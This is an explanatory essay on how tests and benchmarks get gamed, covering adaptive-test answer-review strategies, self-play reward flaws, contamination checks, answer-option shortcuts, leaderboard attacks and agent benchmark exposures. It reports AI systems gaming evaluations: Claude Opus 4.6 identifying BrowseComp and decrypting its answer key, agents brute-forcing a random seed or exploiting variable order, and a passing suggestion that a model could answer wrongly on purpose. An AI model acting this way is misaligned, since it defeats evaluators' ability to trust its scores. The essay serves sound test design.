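A question's *discrimination*, a, measures how sharply success on it depends on ability. If p is the probability of a correct answer, an answer provides a² × p × (1 − p) units of *Fisher information*, which measures how much the answer narrows down the ability estimate. For a given a, information is highest when p is one half, which happens when the question's difficulty equals the candidate's ability. With a = 1, a matched question provides 0.25 units. A question two points easier, which the candidate would get right 88% of the time, provides 0.105.

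Since the test-taker's true ability is unknown, the program matches the difficulty of its questions to its current estimate of that ability. The estimate rises after a right answer and falls after a wrong one. Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, note that the changes in difficulty shrink as the test goes on and the estimate settles.

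### Clues from an easier question

In 1996 Kingsbury described how candidates could exploit these changes in difficulty if they were allowed to go back to earlier questions. A candidate who guesses an answer and then gets an easier question can infer that the guess was wrong, and change it. If this clue were always reliable, a second guess would raise the chance of getting a five-option question right by blind guessing from 20% to 40%. On a true/false question, the candidate would always end up with the right answer.

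People gain much less, mainly because they are bad at judging difficulty. *The Accuracy of Examinee Judgments of Relative Item Difficulty* (Wise, 1997) describes two studies, with 77 and 62 undergraduates, who were not very good at telling which questions were harder. In a third study, with 243 statistics students, using the clue only on guessed answers raised scores slightly on average. Using it on every pair of consecutive questions lowered scores, presumably because it led students to change right answers.

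Live trials were even less favourable. In *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned candidates either to be taught to use difficulty as a clue or to review their answers in the ordinary way. Those who reviewed normally improved significantly more. In *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005) compared six versions of the strategy. Even the best produced no average gain. In that version, candidates knew something about how consistently the program chose questions, and changed an answer only when they were unsure of it and sure about the difficulty.

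### Failing first and correcting later

Howard Wainer described the other strategy in 1993. The candidate deliberately answers everything wrong to get easy questions, then corrects the answers at the end.

Suppose a candidate with an ability of 1 does this on a 30-question test, and every question has a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1. The candidate gets each question right 98% of the time on review, so has a 58% chance of a perfect paper. With one wrong answer, the best-fitting ability estimate is 0.37, well below the true ability, and with two it is −0.36. A perfect paper fits any high ability, so its score depends on a rule chosen by the test's designers. If they assign 3.5, the candidate gains 2.5. If they treat 30 out of 30 as 29.5, the estimate is 1.08, and a candidate with an ability of 2 would lower their score by cheating.

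This probably explains why two studies differ on who benefits. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, found that very able cheats always lost and that others gained at most 0.2 points on the ability scale. Candidates who left without correcting their answers could lose 8 points or more. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, gave perfect papers a score of 3.5 and found that able candidates tended to gain and weak ones to lose. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, found both gains and losses, in simulations and in live tests, and traced them partly to the method of estimating ability.

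Cui and colleagues simulated 10,000 candidates taking a 30-question test under several rules for review. The table shows the average score inflation, with the typical error in brackets, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Without review or cheating, the inflation was 0.00 and the typical error was 0.22.

| Changes allowed | Wrong on purpose, then corrected | Random answers, then corrected | Easier questions used as clues |
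|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 0.13 (0.87) | 0.21 (0.82) | 0.05 (0.23) |
| Five answers, at the end | 0.04 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.32) | 0.05 (0.22) |
| Within blocks of 15 | −0.01 (0.36) | 0.01 (0.36) | 0.05 (0.22) |
| Within blocks of 10 | −0.01 (0.28) | −0.01 (0.27) | 0.05 (0.22) |
| Within blocks of 5 | 0.00 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.23) | 0.05 (0.22) |

Blocks of five almost eliminate the effect of failing first, because the candidate must correct each block before the next one starts, but they don't remove the clues, which are available from one question to the next. Cui and colleagues explain the small gain from clues partly by noting that ruling out one of five options raises the chance of a right guess only from 20% to 25%, but this understates how much a clue helps, since an answer known to be wrong has no chance of being right. A better explanation is that the clue was unreliable. Their program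 chose at random among the 25 most informative questions, so an easier question could also follow a right answer. Such randomization weakens the clue but can't remove it without making the test less adaptive.

The simplest defence is to forbid candidates from going back to change their answers, and Wang, Fellouris and Chang wrote in 2015 that every adaptive test then in use did so. Candidates dislike this rule, which also stops them from fixing careless mistakes. Wang and colleagues proposed a scoring method that counts both the original answer and the correction, so that deliberate mistakes still count against the candidate.

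### Adaptive tests for language models

Researchers have begun to use adaptive tests on language models because these tests need fewer questions. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* describes one for medical knowledge. The program picks the first question at random. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question for that estimate. The estimate uses the model's past answers, but the program doesn't show the model its earlier questions at any step in this cycle.

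To use Kingsbury's strategy, a model must see the previous question, judge whether it is harder than the current one, and go back to change its answer. Putting each question in a new conversation prevents the model from seeing the previous one. If a tester ran the whole test in one conversation, the model could still infer from an easier question that it had just made a mistake, which might help with a related question later. Language models may also judge difficulty better than the students did. These are reasons to keep the questions separate, but they don't show that any model has used such clues.

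### Models that write questions for other models

Adaptive tests aim for questions that the candidate gets right half the time, and some training systems for language models have the same target. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), two copies of a model take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. There is no answer key, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

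1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. After training the Challenger, the program collects 8,000 of its questions, keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the most common answer. Then the cycle repeats.

Suppose the Challenger asks whether a coin tossed yesterday landed heads, and the Solver says yes half the time. A 5–5 split earns the full reward of 1. Most samples of ten split less evenly, but the average reward is still 0.75. The question also passes the filter 89% of the time. The filter's lower limit never applies to yes/no questions, because at least five of ten answers always agree. Training then teaches the Solver to repeat whichever answer happened to win, which doesn't improve its abilities.

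The formula for adaptive tests avoids this problem through the discrimination parameter, a. Able candidates are no better than weak ones at guessing a coin toss, so a is zero and the question provides no information, even though p is one half. Test developers estimate a by trying questions on many people beforehand, whereas R-Zero's reward depends only on the Solver's own consistency. Huang and colleagues motivate this reward with a lower bound, taken from earlier work, on how far the Solver's behaviour is from an optimal policy. The bound is highest when p̂ is one half, but on the coin toss, moving towards that policy only means learning an arbitrary answer.

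The reward can still be useful. Three rounds of training raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9%. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised it only to 45.0%. A fourth round made the model worse. The table shows its scores from a separate analysis, in which Google's Gemini judged whether the Solver's most common answers were correct. The two columns on the right show results when a single model played both roles.

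| Round | Score | Correct labels | Score, single model | Correct labels, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to get worse while 70.6% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces its diversity or amplifies its biases.

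They also report that the questions became harder, citing an unchanged Solver that agreed with GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third's. Ambiguous questions would also lower agreement, so the drop could reflect confusion rather than useful difficulty. The experiments show that labels deteriorate and training eventually fails, but not that the Challenger learned to write questions equivalent to coin tosses, although its reward allows it. A model that answered wrongly on purpose during training could also keep such a curriculum easy.

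### Checking more than difficulty

The filter and the repetition penalty both helped in R-Zero. Without the filter, the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, and without the penalty, the mathematics average fell from 49.1% to 45.8%. Later systems add checks on the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model propose and solve coding tasks, and running the code determines the answer. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on video, a program screens the questions and sets the correct answers.

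Other systems take the answers from documents that the Solver can't see, as *WIST* (2026) does with web pages. This makes the labels more reliable, but a true answer may still be impossible to work out. For example, a Solver asked whether a web page's author missed a train may have to guess, and will then be right half the time. *CasePlay* (2026), which builds medical questions from case reports, therefore rewards the quality of questions as well as their difficulty. However, the model being trained judges the quality, so it may overlook flaws in questions it doesn't understand.

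Examples from outside the loop also help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave the Challenger up to five human-labelled examples at a time and included such examples in the Solver's training. With about 11,600 examples, an 8-billion-weight model averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, against 53.7% for R-Zero. The examples show the Challenger what a sensible question looks like, which it can't learn from a success rate.

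*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) instead rewards the Challenger when three solvers give different answers. This raised the average competition mathematics score by 1.34 points over R-Zero, though its Challenger also had an extra round of training. Rewarding disagreement doesn't exclude arbitrary questions either. Three solvers guessing the result of a coin toss will disagree three times in four, for an average disagreement reward of 0.43 out of 1, while a question they all answer alike earns nothing.

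It isn't clear that a success rate of one half is the best target. *Absolute Zero* gives a higher reward for harder tasks, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced that rule with a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, final accuracy fell by 2%.

### Rewarding regret

Regret-based environment design trains agents in simulated worlds, such as mazes, built by a designer that is usually another program. It rewards the designer for *regret*, the best possible score in an environment minus the learner's score. A maze with no exit has zero regret because no agent could outscore the learner, and so does a maze the learner has mastered. The designer therefore has to build mazes that can be solved but that the learner hasn't yet mastered.

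The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a second agent in the same environments and estimates regret by comparing the two agents' scores. Luck can distort this estimate. Suppose a room has two identical doors with a prize worth 1 point behind one of them, and both agents choose at random. Both average 0.5 points, but if the program compares the second agent's best of ten tries with the first agent's average, it will almost always calculate a regret of 0.5.

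Calculating regret exactly would not help. If the prize is behind the left door, the best strategy for that room is to go left, which scores 1. A learner that can't tell the doors apart averages 0.5 over many such rooms, however long it trains, so the regret never disappears. A designer that maximizes regret may keep building these rooms instead of mazes where the regret is smaller but practice would help. Developers could check for this by measuring whether training on one set of rooms or questions improves the learner's score on new ones of the same kind. This requires extra training runs, but it would show that practice doesn't help with either the identical doors or the coin tosses.

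## Benchmarks that are used again and again

Most published benchmarks keep the same questions for years, unlike systems that write new ones. A high score becomes weaker evidence of ability as a benchmark ages, because copies of its questions get into training data and developers learn the question writers' habits. Entrants can also learn from their earlier scores, and a capable agent may work out which test it is taking.

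### Detecting a memorized benchmark by its order

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions as a file, in a fixed order. A language model trained on that file may memorize both the answers and the order of the questions. Knowing the order doesn't help a model that gets one question at a time, but it can show that the model has seen the file.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical test for whether a model has seen a benchmark, based on the order of its questions. The benchmark must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any other order of its questions would have been equally likely. For a model that has never seen the file, the published order is then no more likely than any other to receive the highest probability. The tester gives the model the benchmark as one long text, records the probability the model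 assigns to it, and repeats this with shuffled copies. In the simplest version, an uncontaminated model has a 1% chance of ranking the published order above all 99 shuffles. Stronger evidence takes more shuffles, and reducing that chance to one in a billion would take about a billion.

To avoid this, the researchers divide the benchmark into r blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle only within blocks. For each block they calculate

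s = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders)

and combine the blocks into the test statistic

t = (mean of s) / (standard deviation of s / √r)

Without contamination, s averages zero, so a large positive t suggests that the model was trained on the file. With 50 blocks, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, t is 3.5, and a value at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 tests. To reach it, the published order would have to beat the average shuffle in only about 69% of the blocks.

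The test needs no access to the training data because the shuffled copies serve as the comparison. They contain the same questions, so the model's knowledge of the subject affects the probabilities of the original and shuffled versions about equally. The tester does need the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which not every company provides.

To see how sensitive the test was, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text mixed with ten known test sets. The test missed the three sets that appeared once and detected the seven that appeared at least ten times, with results that would occur by chance less than once in 10 billion times. In a second experiment, the test began to detect sets at about four copies.

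They then tested four public models. Apart from MMLU, which needed separate treatment, the only suspicious result was for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. Across 28 such tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

The test can produce false positives. On 14 of MMLU's 57 files, it flagged models that could not have seen them, such as GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The questions in those files were probably not in random order. If questions on the same topic are grouped together, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it has never seen the file. The same problem could have affected *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the test and reported that several 7-billion-parameter models were contaminated with multilingual benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions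 about each paragraph. But the test did not flag the base version of Google's Gemma, so question order may not explain all of the results.

Benchmark makers can prevent such false alarms by shuffling their questions once before publication and saying so. The published order then works like a watermark, but the test still won't catch a developer who reshuffled or reworded the questions before training on them. It also usually misses a benchmark that appears only once in the training data, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark.

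Another check is to hide one option of a multiple-choice question and have the model supply it. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 57% of the hidden MMLU options exactly. Some options are easy to guess from the others, so GPT-4 may have guessed some of these rather than remembered them.

### Answering without the question

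A model can also benefit from a test writer's habits without having seen the test. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and its multiple-choice version lists one correct answer and several wrong ones for each. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that two simple rules often identify the correct answer even when the question is hidden.

The first rule eliminates any answer that implies another. If one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The second rule picks the odd one out, since several wrong answers are often variations on the same misconception. Turner applied both rules by hand to 256 questions:

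| Method, with the question hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Eliminate answers that imply others, then guess | 57.1% |
| Pick the odd one out | 73% |
| Use whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guess | 79.6% |

GPT-4, which was given the questions, scored 60% at release. The figures that use the first rule are probably slightly too high because Turner made a logical error when labelling the questions. An automated version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, scored 66.6%.

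TruthfulQA's creators reviewed a draft of this analysis and responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They said they had designed the benchmark for free-form answers and included many paraphrases so that graders could recognize a wrong answer in different words. Their multiple-choice scoring measured the probability of each answer separately. The shortcut became easy to use when other researchers began showing models all the options together.

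The creators released a version with one correct and one wrong answer per question, similar in length and format where possible. They also argued that models had made little use of the shortcut, since nearly all scored higher with two options than with the original set. This argument is only moderately convincing, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers would score 80% on the new version by guessing the rest. To beat 80% on the original version, it would have to get more than half of the remaining questions right through shortcuts. The comparison therefore rules out heavy use of the shortcut but not occasional use.

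The new version has its own patterns. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model on the options alone, and it picked the correct one 83% of the time. True and false answers differ in style, so the model didn't need an odd one out. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using only six such features, including length and hedging, was right 68.9% of the time.

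*Judging by the Cover* describes a program that removes the most revealing pairs of answers and rechecks the rest after each removal. It kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to chance. The ranking of 14 models stayed much the same. But the program targets only those six features, and a trained language model can use many others. Chandak and colleagues give an example from GoldenSwag, which other researchers made by cleaning HellaSwag, a test of common sense. GoldenSwag was harder than HellaSwag for models that were prompted without the question. But a model trained on the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and only 87% on HellaSwag.

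Using a language model to write wrong answers seems to make it easier to pick the right answer without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to help expand MMLU's four answer options to ten, lowering the score for random guessing from 25% to 10%. Yet without the questions, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 39% on MMLU.

One proposal is to remove the options from multiple-choice questions, so that the model answers in its own words and a second model checks the answer against a reference. On a set of mathematics problems, a checker with only 1.7 billion weights scored 0.97 for agreement with a rule-based program, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice results scored 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve unaided. The checker's score weakens the old argument for multiple choice, that free-form answers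 are hard to mark.

### Training on the test to find its patterns

Test designers can look for such habits before they publish. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of the video benchmark VSI-Bench, which raised its score by 18 points. They found a similar weakness in CV-Bench, a vision test, where the same procedure raised the score from 47.3 to 60.3 without any images. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them.

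An ordinary test without images would miss some of the patterns that a model can learn to exploit. Without images, a model that had not been trained on the test scored near 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and those of MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen to require the image. Training on the test added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

A model can learn these patterns even if the test never leaks. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes, and trained a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on seeing the video, but a developer who saw only the first figure could conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

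The researchers then removed the questions that were easiest to answer blind, about 54% of the total. The table shows the trained video model's scores.

| Questions | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 that remained | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the improvement came from which questions were removed. The researchers chose them using hand-written rules. An automatic procedure also beat random removal, but the difference was only 14.1 to 14.7.

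Pruning removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the pruned test are not comparable with scores on the original. Removing questions can also create new patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not rerun their audit on the pruned set. Pruning looks like a reasonable repair for a benchmark already in use, but a designer who finds the patterns before publication can write more varied questions instead. Auditing all of VSI-Bench takes only about 36 minutes on one processor.

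### Learning from the scoreboard

Scores on a test can reveal its answers even when the answers are kept secret. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, publishes the test items but withholds the correct labels. Entrants submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each score on part of the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone with no ability to predict the labels can climb such a leaderboard.

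Suppose a test has n yes-or-no items, and an entrant submits k sets of random answers. Each set gets about half the items right, some slightly more and others slightly fewer. The entrant swaps yes and no in every set that scored below half, so that all the sets now score at least half. On a test of 1,000 items, they are then right 51.3% of the time on average. The entrant can combine these small advantages by giving each item the answer that most of the sets agree on.

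On any item, each set is right with a probability of about ½ + 1/√(2πn). Among k sets, the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones is 2k/√(2πn), with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

| Random submissions | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
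|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard score, 1,000 items | 53% | 60% | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Leaderboard score, 10,000 items | 51% | 53% | 57% | 60% | 71% |

With 500 submissions and 1,000 items, the score is about 71%, although the entrant would still get only half of any new items right. The best of the 500 random sets would score about 55% on its own, so most of the gain comes from combining them. Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the sets that score below 50% instead of inverting them, which would give about 65.5% by the same approximation.

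Kaggle ranks the final results on a separate part of the test, so this attack wouldn't win a competition. It would still mislead anyone who trusts the public leaderboard. Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. On 4,000 items, the critical rounding level is about 1.6 percentage points, while Kaggle rounded to a thousandth of a point.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Even without a margin, only about seven of 500 random submissions would be expected to set a new record, so the attacker learns very little from the rest. The proven bound on the error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 500 submissions to 5,000 raises it by about 11%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack's advantage initially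 grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase would roughly triple it.

A practical version of the Ladder chooses the margin automatically, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. The competition had little overfitting to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the leaderboard only to check for clear improvements are already following the Ladder's rule.

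The Ladder doesn't confirm small but real improvements, and an entrant with several accounts can collect more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. The method also can't protect benchmarks whose answers are public, since developers can privately score as many versions of a model as they like.

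### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. Visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. But its operators let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they released.

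In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. They argue that choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Their simulation doesn't settle the size of the effect, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

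They also ran two small trials on the site. Two identical copies of a model scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so chance alone could explain the first difference. The argument is about selecting lucky scores, so this doesn't refute it. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

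In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. They also said that any company could test private versions and that they had published this policy in March 2024. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, they planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

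New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that suits the Arena's voters best. The operators consider this a benefit, because the site helps companies find their best models. But it is a benefit only if the qualities that win votes there also make a model better elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply ignored the main point, which was that companies could choose the best of dozens of versions and publish only its score.

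Companies also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Replacing 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an offline test of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

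Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the operators depend on the site's reputation. The operators are right that nobody has measured a gain of 100 points from private testing, but the researchers have the better argument about disclosure, because publishing every version's score would let readers see how much selection had taken place. The paper also proposes limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

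### A model that recognized its test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted the answer key to BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder, the model made hundreds of unsuccessful searches for the answer to one question before it flagged the question as a possible test item because it was oddly specific. It then went through benchmarks the question might have come from, found the right one and obtained the answers.

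This worked on two questions. The model confirmed one answer with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed. In four cases, the model looked for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer.

The effect on the score was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model corrects the score from 86.81% to 86.57% in the setup where several agents work together. An improved check had flagged 11 solutions that the model obtained in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model still got eight right, so it lost credit for three. For a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the corresponding score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

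Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such searches. That seems fair, but the case matters for test design. The model did not need to memorize the benchmark, because the clue was in how each question was written. It also turned to this strategy only after normal searching had failed, so the hardest questions, which best separate strong models from one another, are probably the most exposed.

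Blocking known copies of the answers helps, but new copies keep appearing. Wang and colleagues also count search results that reveal only a benchmark's name as contamination, because they can lead an agent to research the test instead of the subject. For another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combines a list of blocked websites with a second model that reads the transcripts for signs that an agent found the answers, and people review the cases it flags. Even this combination is imperfect, since an improved version of the check found three cases that the original had missed.

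### Fresh, private and rotating questions

Writing new questions is the most direct way to find out how much an old benchmark has leaked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* describes GSM1k, a new set of math problems matched in difficulty to the widely used GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 13% lower on the new set. If the matching was good, much of that drop comes from the models' familiarity with the old problems.

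*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a question with a recent date may not be new, since its author may have adapted it from older material. It adds that contamination can inflate scores without changing how the models rank. New questions also repeat the patterns of old ones if their designers reuse the templates, as happened with the 10,000 training questions for VSI-Bench.

Private tests withhold their questions from the public. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language and translation skills, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions, so outsiders can't check the answer key or look for the patterns that Turner, Kurzeja and Brown found in public tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that private testing depends on a trusted third party and creates bottlenecks. Secrecy is also incomplete when the model runs on its developer's own computers,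 because the developer receives every question. A private test still reports scores, so it needs a limit on submissions or a mechanism like the Ladder. Tests for agents may also reveal information through detailed feedback or reused random seeds.

Rotating the questions limits how long any leak is useful, but makes scores from different months harder to compare. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods under the same conditions and regularly updated ones for judging the latest models. Using a fixed benchmark to compare methods is sensible if they share the same underlying model, since any contamination should then affect them about equally.

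A designer can combine these approaches by writing one pool of questions, publishing a random half and keeping the other half private. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises designers to hold back some items and to build contamination checks into the benchmark. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally hard, and a model that does much better on the public half has probably benefited from its publication. With 1,000 questions in each half and scores around 80%, a difference of more than about 3.5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison can't reveal patterns in how the questions were constructed, because both halves share them. To find those, the designer would also need an audit like that of Brown and colleagues.

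## Agent environments that reveal how they were built

Keeping a test's questions private protects it only if nothing else gives the answers away, and an agent has more places to look for them than a model that sees only the text of a question. An agent that repairs software or analyses data works on a computer for minutes or days. It can read files and their earlier versions, run programs, often search the web, and sometimes get a score for each attempt. Whatever it saves at one step is available at the next. Realistic work requires all of this, but any of it can reveal something about how the designers built the test.

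### Five sources of exposure

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use the word *exposure* for anything that lets an agent score well without the ability the benchmark should measure. They sort exposures by where they arise:

| Source | What the agent can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published answer | The fix for a software bug is already online |
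| Hidden state | Files or settings that the designers meant to withhold | Test labels sit on the agent's machine |
| Generation mechanism | Regularities in how a program produced the task | The random seed is easy to guess |
| Interaction feedback | Scores and error messages | The error on each case reveals the right value |
| Evaluation pipeline | Flaws in how the benchmark measures and awards scores | A speed test repeats its inputs |

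An agent does not always use an exposure. In one task from AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, an agent had to write a fast program that joins two tables of data. The designers had stored the expected number of matches and a checksum among the test files, and a program that just returned those values would have been extremely fast. The agent wrote a genuine solution instead. A score can also be wrong when the agent isn't trying to exploit anything. On WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the summary, but the empty submission received full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an exposure existed, whether the agent used it, and whether the score overstated the agent's ability.

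To measure the overstatement, they subtract the score an agent would get by the intended route:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

They could calculate this gap for five cases. Two come from *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of day-long tasks from ByteDance's research group Seed.

| Case | Source | With the shortcut | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chapter summary | Evaluation pipeline | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
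| Program synthesis (EdgeBench) | Evaluation pipeline | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 |
| Fluid dynamics (EdgeBench) | Interaction feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | Generation mechanism | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science, a set of research problems | Answer source | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

The last row is a weaker comparison than the others. The paper presents it as the effect of removing access to the answers, but it compares the average for runs that closely matched the source paper with the average for all other runs. An agent that failed to find the source paper may have been doing worse in other ways. Comparisons happened to exist only for these five cases, so they show how large the gap can get rather than how large it usually is.

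### Variables listed in causal order

The researchers built three of the paper's clearest examples as probes, using tasks from a machine-learning benchmark called MLS-Bench that otherwise had no such problems. They wanted examples of shortcuts that rarely appear in ordinary runs, so the probes don't show how often agents take these shortcuts.

The first probe was about causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables influence which. Direction is the hard part, because two variables are equally correlated whichever one is the cause. A program that simulates such data has to calculate causes before their effects, and this one also listed the variables in that order. The agent's code considered only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. With ten variables, the order of the list gives the direction of all 45 possible links,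 so the code only has to find out which links exist, which ordinary regression can do.

Nothing in the submitted code looked improper, because causal discovery methods often make assumptions about structure. A reviewer would have had to know how the generator worked to see the problem. Shao and colleagues recommend shuffling the variables before the agent sees them.

Even after the variables are shuffled, their variances often reveal the causal order in simulated data, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). Suppose X is random noise with a variance of 1, Y is X plus fresh noise of the same size, and Z is Y plus fresh noise again. The variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. Reisach and colleagues tested a baseline that only does this sorting and then runs regressions. On common simulated benchmarks,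 it performed about as well as well-known methods, and those methods did much worse once the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance. In real data, the cue mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of units, since switching from metres to millimetres multiplies a variance by a million.

Even after rescaling, the data may still reveal the order of the variables. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y but 0.82 between Y and Z, because the same amount of new noise matters less further down the chain. Anyone who knew that the simulator added equal noise at each step could still tell which end came first.

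### Searching for the seed

In the second probe, the agent had to write a program for a *bandit* problem, in which the program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and must try different ones to learn which is best. Each round, the program also saw a list of numbers, called the context, that affected the rewards. The test drew everything from a pseudo-random generator whose seed was a visible setting in the command that started the test.

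One agent wrote the seed 42 into its program. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first context to within 10⁻¹². It used that seed to calculate the hidden reward parameters and picked the best option in every round. This raised the score from about 0.4, which a genuine strategy would earn, to a perfect 1.0. The match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the context were a single number between 0 and 1, a wrong seed would come that close about twice in a trillion tries, so the chance of a false match among 200,000 seeds would be below one in a million.

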